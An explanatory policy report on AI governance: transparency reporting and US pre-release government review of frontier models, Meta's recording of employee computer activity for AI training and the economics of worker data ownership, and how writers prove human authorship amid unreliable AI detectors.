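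A law could instead require the report before internal use begins. That would cover the whole period of risk, but it would worsen the rush and might reveal products to rivals months in advance. Arnold and Llerena prefer regular reports that also cover unreleased models, an approach METR also supports. With quarterly reports, the model from January would appear in the report for January to March, and the law could allow the developer to delay publishing sensitive details.

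Quarterly reports can still arrive up to three months after a model goes into use. Until then, outsiders have to judge it from what they know about earlier models. This is reasonable when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, but less so as progress speeds up. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, one quarter now brings as much progress as two did.

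SB 53 already combines the two approaches, requiring public reports at release and confidential summaries of internal-use assessments every three months. But the summaries cover only assessments the developer has made, so a developer that makes none has nothing to send, unless its own framework required an assessment. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a developer cannot avoid reporting a risk by failing to look for it.

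The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The notice contains little information about the model's safety, but the Commission learns that the model exists and can ask about it.

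## US government testing of AI models before release

California and New York require developers to send officials documents about their models, while the US federal government has asked for access to the models so it can test them before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed such testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs the tests. On May 5, 2026, the Trump administration announced agreements between the center and several leading developers, as the consulting firm EY noted in a client alert.

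Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos in April, and its advanced hacking abilities prompted the White House to work on a broader arrangement.

### What the June order made voluntary

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The administration had shelved a draft in May after some administration officials and the industry raised concerns. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other early users got it, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days.

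The order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for developers by August 1. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer may use the framework to ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next. The 30-day limit applies only to the time before those partners get access, not to how long they may have the model before the public does.

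All of this is optional for the developer. The order also says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it, and that the order cited none. The administration therefore gave up little by including this disclaimer. The disclaimer also applies to only one section of the order, so officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, including those on exports and government purchasing.

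In June, commentators disagreed about where the executive order would lead. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as a victory for people who want AI to develop quickly. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it created. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observed that a mandatory system would need the same kind of benchmark.

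### Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's delay

On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had opened to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public, perhaps because it could not reliably tell which users were foreigners. It restored them on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare.

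Other developers could now see that officials were able to take a leading product off the market for 19 days without any new law. Anthropic cannot have been penalized for declining the framework, because officials had not yet written it. There is also no good evidence that Anthropic had refused to let the government test the models.

Two weeks after the controls, on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government toward a general release. On July 8, after 12 days of restricted access, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

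### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had been allowed to read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. By then a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was calling for the framework's publication.

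The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the arrangement. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's case. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September but the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

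On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another, which the government cites on legal authority, is a draft executive order from May 24. The other 28 are messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, naming the partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

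The earliest of these messages is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the latest is dated September 17. Officials were therefore approving early users five weeks before they finished the framework, and they continued after GPT-5.6 had reached the public. The list does not identify the developers or show whether officials ever rejected a partner or delayed another launch.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments.

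### The September commitments

On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a short document with Trump at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Mascellino (2026) uses in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

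The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this. The commitment to outside audits goes beyond what California requires. But the companies did not agree to government testing, and the document contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

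The document does say that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the document only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The commitments could become enforceable sooner through developers' own safety frameworks. If a developer copied the promise of an outside audit into its framework, California could fine it for skipping the audit.

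Londono (2026) welcomed the September document on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling it a step toward self-regulation that left some questions unanswered. That judgment applies to the document's promises about audits and boards, but it does not resolve the objections to the secret review framework, which the document did not replace.

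### Is it a license?

The White House bases its position on the text of the order, which creates no duty to submit a model and no penalty for releasing one without review. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics partly defended this approach in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*. He preferred it to proposals that would require a "federal permission slip" for every model, but warned that classified benchmarks and official discretion could turn the review into a gatekeeping system that favors established companies.

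Critics think this has already happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, called the program an involuntary licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion in August, arguing that officials now set the standards, choose the early users and decide when the public gets a model. The Foundation favors innovation and light regulation, while the Center is a progressive group hostile to Trump, so their agreement makes the claim somewhat more credible. The Lawfare analysis adds less independent support because Adam Conner wrote both it and the Center's article.

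A license normally requires someone to get permission before acting and lets the authorities punish anyone who acts without it. The release of GPT-5.6 largely fits the first part, since OpenAI wanted a general release, held it back at the government's request and went ahead once officials agreed. No developer is known to have refused such a request and released its model anyway, so nobody outside the government knows whether officials would punish one that did. The Center writes that the administration was "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", but the export controls on Anthropic do not prove this, because officials may have acted out of concern about the models' hacking abilities. The Center acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

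Critics also found the process less orderly than the word "license" suggests. An applicant for a driving license can look up what the test covers, but the Foundation complained in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

### What declining could cost

If a developer declines a review, the US government could impose export controls on its model soon after launch. By then customers may have built products on the model. Losing access would disrupt their work and the developer's sales, and they might switch permanently to a rival.

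The government is also a large customer. Since February, the Defense Department has been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the terms on which the company would provide AI for classified systems. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for such work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use AI, not about testing before release, but a developer would still have it in mind when deciding whether to grant an official's request.

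### Why developers took part

Customers' suspicion is a poor explanation for developers' cooperation. Unraveling only works if customers can see who has disclosed and who has stayed silent, but here the benchmark is classified and the government will not name the participants. OpenAI did announce that it had shown GPT-5.6 to officials, but Altman presented the resulting restriction as a disappointment, which a company using the review to win customers' trust would be unlikely to do.

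If every other leading developer submitted its models, officials themselves might suspect that the one holdout had something to hide. But they would not have to rely on suspicion for long, because they could test the model as soon as it was on sale. They can also get cooperation more directly by threatening the release.

The timing suggests that official pressure caused OpenAI's delay. The company changed its launch plans within two weeks of the action against Anthropic, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says it did so under pressure from the administration. A single launch is weak evidence, and OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns. But it is difficult for a company to treat a request as ordinary when it comes from officials who have just removed a rival's product.

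Pressure explains the earlier testing less well. Anthropic and OpenAI began giving the government access in 2024, long before the export controls. They may have wanted expert help finding faults, a good relationship with officials, or a way to avoid stricter laws. Letting officials test a model is also a much smaller concession than letting them decide when it goes on sale, because the developer can still keep its launch date.

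These motives would be easier to separate if the government promised never to restrict a model merely because its developer had skipped the review. If developers then kept submitting models for testing but stopped delaying launches, that would suggest they value the testing and had accepted the delays under pressure.

### Why secrecy makes refusal riskier

A developer that knows the criteria can work out whether officials are likely to object to its model. If the criteria are secret, the developer has to guess, and having a safe model gives it less protection against objections.

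Suppose that taking part costs a developer 12 days of sales, the length of GPT-5.6's restricted period, and removes the risk of a forced withdrawal, which would cost the equivalent of 60 days of sales once lost customers are included. A developer should then take part if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 12/60, or 20%. The table shows which developers would take part if they knew only what share of models officials would block.

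| Share of models officials would block | Expected loss from declining under secret criteria | Who takes part if criteria are public | Who takes part if criteria are secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 × 60 = 18 days | Only developers of those models | Everyone |
| 10% | 0.10 × 60 = 6 days | Only developers of those models | No one |

In the first row, secrecy brings in the 70% of developers whose models officials would have allowed anyway. In the second, it deters even the developers whose models worry officials most. The government can reverse that second result by increasing the sales a developer would lose in a withdrawal. If a withdrawal meant 150 days of lost sales, the expected loss in the second row would rise to 15 days and every developer would take part. Vague criteria therefore produce broad cooperation when the possible punishment is severe. This gives developers a reason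 to take Anthropic's example seriously even if they think a repeat is unlikely.

The calculation overstates what a developer gains by cooperating, because officials have not publicly guaranteed that they will leave its model alone afterward. A developer may still cooperate to avoid offending the people who will judge its next model.

Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. If officials delay one company's model and approve a rival's, the first company cannot tell whether its model was more dangerous or officials simply disliked its executives. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this discretion to favor companies in which he or his family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. Both examples are hypothetical. A new company would be in the weakest position, since it might not have seen the rules.

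### What would make refusal possible

Publishing the criteria would let developers judge their own risk of having a model "covered". The government has a fair reason to keep the benchmark questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well on them, but it could still publish which abilities it tests for and what result makes a model "covered". The computing power used to train a model is an easier measure because the developer knows it in advance. But Tech Policy Press warns that later training can add dangerous abilities without much computing power, and recommends using any such threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

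A deadline would keep a request for more time from becoming an indefinite ban. Under such a rule, the developer could release its model to the public after 30 days unless officials gave written reasons for stopping the release. The rule would need an exception for a model that turned out to be unusually dangerous, but officials would have to justify using that exception. The order's own limit would not have helped OpenAI, because it does not cover the period when only trusted partners have the model.

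A ban on retaliating against developers that refuse a review is harder to write, because the government must still be able to act if their models are dangerous. The ban could require the same evidence of danger whether or not a developer agreed to a review, and forbid officials to count a refusal as evidence. To enforce this, a court would need to see how officials had treated comparable models, including those of companies that cooperated.

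Developers would also need a court that could hear their cases quickly. A company that agrees to an informal request currently has no official decision to appeal. Companies under export controls can raise constitutional claims, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

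The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This would make a nominally voluntary system openly compulsory. Developers could still have more freedom than OpenAI had in June, because they would know what officials could demand and could ask a judge to overrule them.

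## Recording employees' work to train AI

Employers rarely need to persuade their staff to accept monitoring. US law generally gives workers no rights over the data their work generates, and most employers that collect this data do not let anyone opt out. Employers now have a new reason to collect it, because a recording of someone doing a job can help train an AI system to do the same job. The recording may therefore affect what the employee can earn later.

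### Meta's tracking program

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. It called the program the Model Capability Initiative. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal memos, Meta was building AI agents to carry out office tasks on their own, but its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesman promised that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to judge employees' performance.

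Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents would do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed them. Meta was also about to lay off 10% of its workforce.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth told staff in the United States they could not refuse to take part, and that privacy law and worker protections ruled out the same program in Europe. RTÉ reported that the software ran on hundreds of websites, including LinkedIn, Wikipedia and Slack. Employees feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them.

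Some employees ignored the software's requests for permission or disabled it, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026). Others complained that it slowed their computers. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the program, as Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

In a concession on June 2, Meta said employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for a complete exemption. Meta reserved the exemption for a few groups, such as remote workers with poor internet connections, according to Gülen (2026), in *Wow Meta thanks for 30 whole minutes off the surveillance leash*. In the memo, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*, Meta defended its privacy protections but acknowledged complaints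 about personal data, battery life and control. The petition passed 1,800 signatures, and its supporters demanded that Meta scrap the program "entirely, immediately, forever".

On June 18, Meta learned that anyone in the company could open databases of the material the program had collected, and its first fix did not work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Suspends Internal AI Training Programme Amid Privacy Breach*. The records included private conversations, transcripts and performance data. eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* reported that Meta said it had no sign that employees had misused their access. Meta paused the program on June 22, according to Stan (2026), *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*.

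The program was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not canceled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if the program resumed. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the data it had already collected.

### What gave employees leverage

Meta moved from requiring participation towards making it optional in two steps, probably for different reasons. The June 2 concessions came after weeks of protest and before anyone had found the security flaw, so the protest is the most likely explanation. The suspension came four days after Meta discovered the flaw. It might have happened without the petition, although the petition had made the program more embarrassing to defend. The offer to make a revived program optional followed both events, so its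 cause is harder to identify.

The employees also had some practical power, because Meta needed their cooperation to collect examples of how people really use computers. It would get no examples from employees who disabled the recorder, and misleading ones from those who changed how they worked while it was running. Meta could have disciplined employees who resisted, but that would not have made their behavior natural again.

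Staff won another reversal in the same month. Meta had moved roughly 6,500 people into AI training roles, a reassignment employees called "the draft". Six weeks later it told them it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). Meta may therefore have been trying to calm its workforce generally, as well as responding to complaints about the recording. European employees did not have to petition against the recording program because the law had kept Meta from including them from the start.

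An optional program could still pressure employees to take part. If managers could see who had declined, some employees might join to avoid looking uncooperative or slow. Meta's promise not to use the data in performance reviews would limit that pressure only if it also kept managers from learning who had declined.

Few employers offer enough choice to test this. In a 2024 survey of US firms by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, 75% said they collected data on workers through monitoring tools. Of these, 90% said workers could not opt out. So at most 7.5% of the firms surveyed collected such data and let workers refuse. These figures do not show whether workers who refused lost pay, promotions or good assignments.

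### What workers do when they learn about AI training

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) studied how workers respond when they learn that records of their work can train AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the results from the paper's March 2026 version in *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The researchers recruited 971 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and randomly split them into two groups. One group watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. The other watched a similar video that did not mention this use of data.

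The researchers then offered everyone $10 for their past survey data. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the control group. The informed group was also less willing to take further surveys at their usual pay. Selling the data could affect participants' own work, since an AI system that imitates survey takers could compete with them for income.

Cullen and colleagues interpret refusal as workers protecting their future bargaining power. But one person's answers are a tiny part of the data such a system needs, so withholding them does little to protect her bargaining power. Many of those who refused may have objected to helping build their own replacement, even though their refusal would not stop it.

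An earlier version of the experiment, with 1,039 full-time US workers in early 2025, found a much smaller effect on actual sharing. Participants could let the researchers use their answers to develop AI, and the video reduced the share who agreed by about 3%, though this was only marginally significant statistically. The video had a larger effect on what participants said they would do at their main jobs. An index of their unwillingness to document their work, demonstrate their skills or accept more monitoring rose by 35%.

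The 2025 experiment also suggested that competition might weaken a worker's position. Participants named their price for taking a 100-minute survey that would help build an AI model of their own answers. Those who had seen the video about training asked for $13 more than the control group. When the researchers warned that they might use other people's data if the price was too high, the gap shrank to $4. The $13 gap was not statistically significant, so the comparison is only suggestive.

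The researchers asked participants who had seen the training video about three possible policies. The most popular would let each worker sell or withhold her own data. Support for it was about 70% according to the paper's text, but 64% according to its chart. The chart also shows that 46% supported letting workers decide jointly and 17% opposed it. The same share, 46%, supported a ban on using ordinary work data to develop AI.

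### How a recording changes next year's pay

Cullen and colleagues then built a model to compare these policies. It has one firm, several workers and two periods, such as this year and next year.

This year, the firm and each worker agree on a wage, and the worker decides how much of her knowledge to reveal in her recorded work. Her output equals the amount of knowledge she reveals. She can hide some of it, for instance by leaving steps undocumented or using a private chat account, but hiding may take effort. The firm uses the records to train an AI system.

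Next year, the firm and each worker negotiate again. If they fail to agree, the firm can put the AI system in her place. The worker's wage is a fixed share of what the firm gains by employing her:

wage = share × (output with her − output without her).

Suppose a worker produces 100 and is paid half of what the firm gains by employing her. Without AI, the firm would get nothing from her position if she left, so she earns 50. If the firm has an AI system that can produce 60 in her place, it gains only 40 by employing her, and she earns 20. She is as productive as before, but her pay has fallen because the firm now has an alternative.

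The result depends on two limits on contracts. The firm cannot specify in a contract which knowledge a worker must reveal, because it doesn't know what she knows. It also cannot commit to next year's wage. A worker whose pay was guaranteed for the rest of her career would have little to fear from being recorded.

A worker who understands this has a reason to hide what she knows, which lowers output this year and makes the AI system worse. In the extreme case, workers lose nothing by hiding what they know, and nobody reveals anything. The firm then gets no AI system and no output this year, so both it and its workers do worse than if AI did not exist. A firm in this position would benefit from making a binding promise not to train AI on its employees' work.

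A ban on workplace recording would also restore the old wages. But in the model, it amounts to a ban on the AI system, so everyone gives up whatever the system could have added.

If a worker owns the record of her work, she can withdraw both her labor and her data when negotiations fail. Revealing more no longer weakens her own position, so she stops hiding, but it can still weaken the position of her colleagues.

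### An example with two workers

Ana and Ben do the same job and know the same things. Each produces 100 and earns half of what the firm gains by employing them. An AI system that has learned from either of them can produce 60 in any position. A second record does not improve it, because it contains nothing new. Each worker owns her or his record and can withdraw it. The wage formula gives next year's pay:

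| Records the firm can use | Ana's wage | Ben's wage | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ana's | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| Ben's | 20 | 50 | 130 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 160 |

In the second row, Ana still earns 50 because if she left, she would take her record with her, and the firm would have neither her nor the AI system. Ben earns only 20 because the firm could replace him with a system trained on Ana's record.

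Each record is therefore worth 30 to the firm, whether or not it has the other one. If the firm splits that gain equally with the seller, it pays 15 for each record. Ana and Ben each gain 15 by selling, whatever the other does, but each sale costs the other worker 30. If both sell, each gets a wage of 20 plus a payment of 15, for a total of 35, compared with 50 if neither sells. The firm keeps 130 instead of 100.

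In this example, Ana and Ben still do all the work, and total output is still 200. The AI system matters only because the firm could use it.

With a third identical worker, the firm has even less reason to pay for a record. Once it has two workers' records, the third adds nothing to the system and doesn't further weaken anyone's bargaining position. This is true of each of the three records, so the firm pays nothing for any of them and each worker gets 20. Cullen and colleagues prove more generally that when three or more workers have equal skills and interchangeable data, individual ownership leaves all of them worse off than if the AI system did not exist, no matter how large their share in wage negotiations.

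Now suppose Ana and Ben negotiate together. If the talks fail, the firm loses both workers and both records, so it has no AI system to fall back on. An agreement is therefore worth the full 200 to the firm, and the workers get half of that, or 50 each. Joint bargaining helps them only by removing the firm's alternative, since their share is still one half.

Joint bargaining matters more when the AI system is better than the workers. If it can produce 120 in each position, total output rises from 200 to 240. Here is what each worker would receive next year, including any payment for a record:

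| | AI produces 60 | AI produces 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 50 | 50 |
| Firm owns the records | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker owns a record and sells it separately | 35 | 35 |
| Workers own the records jointly | 50 | 60 |

With the better system, the firm keeps 120 under joint ownership and 170 if the workers sell separately. It would therefore prefer separate sales, although even joint ownership leaves it with more than the 100 it would have without AI.

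### Why this is not unraveling

In the example, the firm already knows that Ben produces 100, so it learns nothing bad about him if he refuses to sell his record. His wage falls because the firm has Ana's record, which makes this a data externality.

The incentives also differ from those in unraveling, where people with the best information disclose first. When a firm owns the records and its AI system copies the best worker, that worker has the strongest reason to hold back because she has the most to lose by revealing her methods. A mediocre colleague loses nothing by being recorded, because the system would not learn from him. Cullen and colleagues note that AI companies often ask call centers for recordings of their top performers.

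Disclosure can still spread from one worker to the next. Suppose the firm owns all the records in the first version of the example. If Ben hides everything, Ana lowers her own wage next year by 30 when she reveals what she knows. If Ben has already revealed everything, the AI system can produce 60 without her help, so hiding what she knows no longer protects her wage, and she has no reason to keep doing it if it takes any effort. The chain of disclosures would look the same as in unraveling, but a rule against penalizing those who refuse would not help, because the firm would pay Ana less whether or not she had refused.

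Both processes could operate in the same workplace. If an employer also used recordings to assess performance, fast workers would want to share theirs, and managers might suspect that anyone who declined was slow. A rule that kept recordings out of performance reviews would reduce the pressure to share them, but the employer could still use one worker's recording to train an AI system that weakens another worker's bargaining position.

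One of Meta's concessions, a 30-minute pause in recording, lets an employee keep her bank details out of the data but does little to protect her job, because thousands of colleagues can still show a model how to use a dropdown menu. For the same reason, Meta could have exempted many individuals without much harm to its models. Employees had more influence when they resisted together.

### Bargaining together

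The case for collective ownership is strongest when workers know much the same things. If each knows something different and the AI system needs all of it, the firm cannot easily replace one worker's record with another's, so individual owners can charge more. Differences in skill also make joint bargaining harder, because an expert whose record is worth far more than her colleagues' may not want to split the proceeds equally. The model does not include such disputes.

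The model also assumes that the firm can get data only from its own workers. If it could buy equally useful recordings from another company, its employees would still face an AI system even if they withdrew all of theirs. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes a growing market for data that can train robots. Investment in robotics startups has reached about $10 billion a quarter. A photograph with the article shows factory workers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu wearing cameras on their heads. If recordings made there could train robots for factories elsewhere, a union in one factory would have little control over the supply of data. McCullough and colleagues call for stronger labor laws and more power for workers.

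Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers and creative professionals should be able to bargain jointly, across employers, with the companies that build AI products. Joint bargaining would address the problem of substitutes better than separate agreements if the group included most of the people whose work a developer could use instead.

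In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa considers a remedy in which firms that use workers' data to automate jobs would pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. Workers could share in the gains even if they were unable to withhold their data and their individual records were worth almost nothing. The payment would compensate them but would not give them a way to refuse the use of their data.

In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won a contract that bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. Although the union negotiated this protection collectively, it depends on each actor's consent, so actors could still have to compete with one another if studios prefer to hire those who agree. In the model, workers gain their advantage by deciding together whether the firm may use anyone's data, which individual consent does not let them do.

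*Contested Transparency* (2023), by the economist Gabriel Burdin and three colleagues, examined more than 21,000 European workplaces. Those with works councils or similar bodies representing employees were more likely to monitor staff digitally. The researchers had expected that these bodies might discourage such monitoring, since many countries give them a right to be consulted about new technology. Larger workplaces are more likely to have both representation and digital monitoring, so the researchers also compared workplaces just above and just below the size at which national rules provide for representation. The result was in the same direction.

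Burdin and his colleagues suggest that employees are less inclined to resist data collection because their representatives can limit how managers use the data. Cullen and colleagues' model gives a similar prediction for AI training, since workers who own their data jointly have no reason to hide what they know. The European data are from 2019 and concern performance monitoring, so they do not show whether representatives would accept recordings meant to train AI that could do their members' jobs.

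## Proving how much of a piece of work AI did

Although Meta's employees protested when the company recorded how they worked, some students and writers now record themselves to prove that they did the work without AI or used it only as the rules allowed. A polished essay or cover letter used to be some evidence that its author could write and had made an effort. Anyone can now produce one in seconds with AI, so a reader who wants to judge the author's ability or effort needs evidence of how she wrote it.

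### How written applications lost their value

Employers cannot check a cover letter the way they can check a diploma. Under a theory the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, such a signal can still be informative if able applicants need less effort than others to produce a good one, because then only they find the effort worthwhile. If writing a good letter takes no effort, everyone can send one and employers learn nothing from it.

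In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied this change on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, so they could compare the market before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal responded to the particular job.

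Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored helped a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a $15 cut. Employers had been right to value tailoring, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After ChatGPT, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher on tailoring.

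Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any information from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to charge more, and they could no longer show that they were worth the price. The simulation overstates the change by 2024, when employers still gave some weight to tailored proposals.

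Charging for a signal can restore some of its meaning. LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes a freelance platform where workers could state their availability for free, and 88.6% claimed to be available for at least 30 hours a week, however busy they were. When the platform charged about $0.30 a week for an "Available Now" badge, employers who could see the badges signed 2.6% more contracts than those who could not. But the badge only shows that a freelancer wants work, not whether she will do it herself.

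### Recording the drafting

A process record shows how a document developed. One widely promoted tool for making one is Authorship, from the writing-software company Grammarly. Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship* explains that it logs whether the writer typed or pasted each passage, how long she worked and over how many sessions. It also flags text as probably AI-generated. The writer can share all this as a report. Grammarly says students can see their data but cannot alter them before sharing.

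AI detectors are unreliable, which gives honest writers a reason to want a record of how they wrote their work. A plagiarism checker can point to the passage a student copied, while a detector gives only a score. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The test dates from 2023 and newer detectors may do better, and Goldbach founded a company in this field. Still, a student who is wrongly flagged has little evidence to offer unless she kept a record. One student at the University of Florida valued Authorship because "the way I write is similar to language used by GPTs".

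Teachers could avoid the problem by having students write in class. Gortmaker (2026), in *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, thinks the drawbacks of this are too great in advanced courses. He would use a replay of the drafting to start a conversation with the student.

*You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) gives writers outside universities similar advice. It tells them to build an audit trail before anyone accuses them, and says this takes twenty minutes.

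### Who requires a record

Some courses have begun to require process records. In spring 2025, Florida tried Authorship in several writing courses, where students could use it but got no points for doing so. *Gain Insight Into Student Writing in the AI Era* (Caloiaro and Lilienthal, 2025) reports that about 40% of students used it for at least one piece of writing. Caloiaro teaches at Florida and Lilienthal works for Grammarly. Their next steps included a "shift from voluntary to required use", to test whether it would change how students write.

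At St. John's University, instructors decide whether an assignment uses Grammarly Authorship. If it does, students should include the report with their work, according to the university's *How do I view a student's Grammarly Authorship submission?*. Grammarly also gives instructors an overview of the whole class's reports so they can focus on outliers. There is no good evidence that any university requires process records in all its courses. The University of Michigan's Rackham graduate school instead requires applicants to attest that they alone wrote their essays, and they can lose their place for a false statement, according to GradPilot.

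Publishers mostly ask for a statement too. Hachette requires authors to disclose whether they used AI (Briefly, *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*), and it withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use (Wall, 2026, *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*). There is no good evidence that any major publisher or freelance client routinely requires a drafting record, but an author suspected of using AI may suddenly need one.

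### Authors who had to prove it

In July 2026, Jerry Falade had a two-book deal worth more than $2 million with Minotaur, which had outbid 13 other publishers. After an editor raised questions, his agents withdrew the novel, writing that they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). Publishers have a financial reason to care how much of a book AI wrote, because US copyright does not protect AI-generated text and a rival might be free to copy it.

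Falade said he had used AI for research but not for writing. He also had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). His agents said parts of his account had changed, so they may have lost confidence in him for reasons unrelated to the quality of his records.

In November, a British publisher scanned *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, with the detector Pangram, which flagged it as possibly written by AI. Her agent withdrew it from sale to publishers, and foreign deals began to fall through, including one for two books in Germany, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). In a letter that Kathleen Schmidt reposted, the agent acknowledged that O'Connor Mertens had produced eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but still saw a "significant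 question-mark" over the book. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and has offered her drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

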